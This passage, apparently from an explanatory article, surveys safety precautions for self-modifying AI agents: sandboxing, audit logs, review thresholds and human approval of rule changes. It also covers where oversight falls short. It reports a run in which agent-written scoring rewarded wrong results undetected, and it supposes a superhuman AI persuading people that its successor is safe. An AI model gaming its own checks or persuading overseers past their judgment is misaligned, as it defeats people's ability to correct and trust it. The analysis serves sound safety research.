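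For the same reason, handing all safety research to AI would not remove the need for human judgment. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) points out that creating the AI that does this research would then be the last safety work people do themselves. He doubts they could do it well without a clearer idea of what might go wrong.

### Precautions in self-modifying systems

Researchers mostly try to keep self-modifying agents safe by limiting what the agents can reach. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents run in isolated environments with strict time limits, and the archive records every change so that people can trace and undo it. For Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues also cut off general access to outside networks, limited memory and computing power, and published logs of the agents' actions. Partly for safety, they kept the agents from controlling the evaluation or, in the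 main experiments, the choice of parents.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes similar isolation for another self-editing coding agent. It warns that a bad edit can persist in the agent's descendants and calls for a new safety review before anyone uses such a system more widely.

Isolation works when the danger comes from the agent's actions. It gives less protection once people use the agent's results outside the test environment. For example, a flawed training method does no harm inside that environment but could affect every model a company later trains with it.

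Other precautions limit which changes a system accepts. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent, also called the Infinity Machine, that can't edit its own core. The core controls scoring and spending, and it can restore earlier versions. It rejects any change that makes results noticeably worse or raises costs by more than half. If a change raises the score by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the core holds it for a person to review. This rule is sensible because a sudden large gain may come from a fault in the test.

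These checks were not enough when the system ran without people. In three such runs, agents chose the problem and wrote the scoring program, and other agents tried to find mistakes in it. Ganesan reports that in one run the score rewarded the wrong results and none of the checks caught it. The checks could show that a program behaved as its author described, but apparently not that the author had chosen the right thing to measure.

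Human approval takes effort, which may not decrease with practice. *From Software Factory to Solution Factory* (2026) studied a group of software agents whose working rules could change only with a person's consent. Each change had a recorded author, reason and approver, which made failures easier to trace, but the human effort did not decline by itself. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends independent reviewers and says researchers should test whether oversight still works each time a system changes how it improves. A system that improves faster would therefore need more frequent tests.

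### What developers have not solved

The developers don't expect today's precautions to be enough for much stronger systems. Zhang and colleagues write that self-modifying systems could "evolve far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret", and that isolation and controlled tests may become infeasible. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers are confident that their experiments were safe, but say that larger versions might not be. They leave open what role people should play, since the system accepts or rejects its own changes without human approval.

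Keeping a person in the loop may not help if that person can't judge what the AI proposes. Conitzer compares this to a judge who has to decide on bail but sees only that a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges hesitate to overrule a simple program in a familiar setting, people will find it harder to overrule a superhuman AI that argues its successor is safe.

There is also no agreement on when recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group on this question at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety organization. One member withdrew because he could not imagine any reasonable list of conditions. The others produced a long list, ranging from better computer security to a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI. Conitzer thinks the suggestions varied so widely because the members were imagining very different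 outcomes, from a stronger version of current AI to an AI whose thinking people could not follow at all.

Competition could undermine even an agreed list. Some people at the event compared the situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody started the process, but each company or country gains by starting it whatever the others do. Others rejected the comparison. If the comparison is right, developers may go ahead even when they know they can't supervise the result, unless they can verify that their rivals are holding back too.
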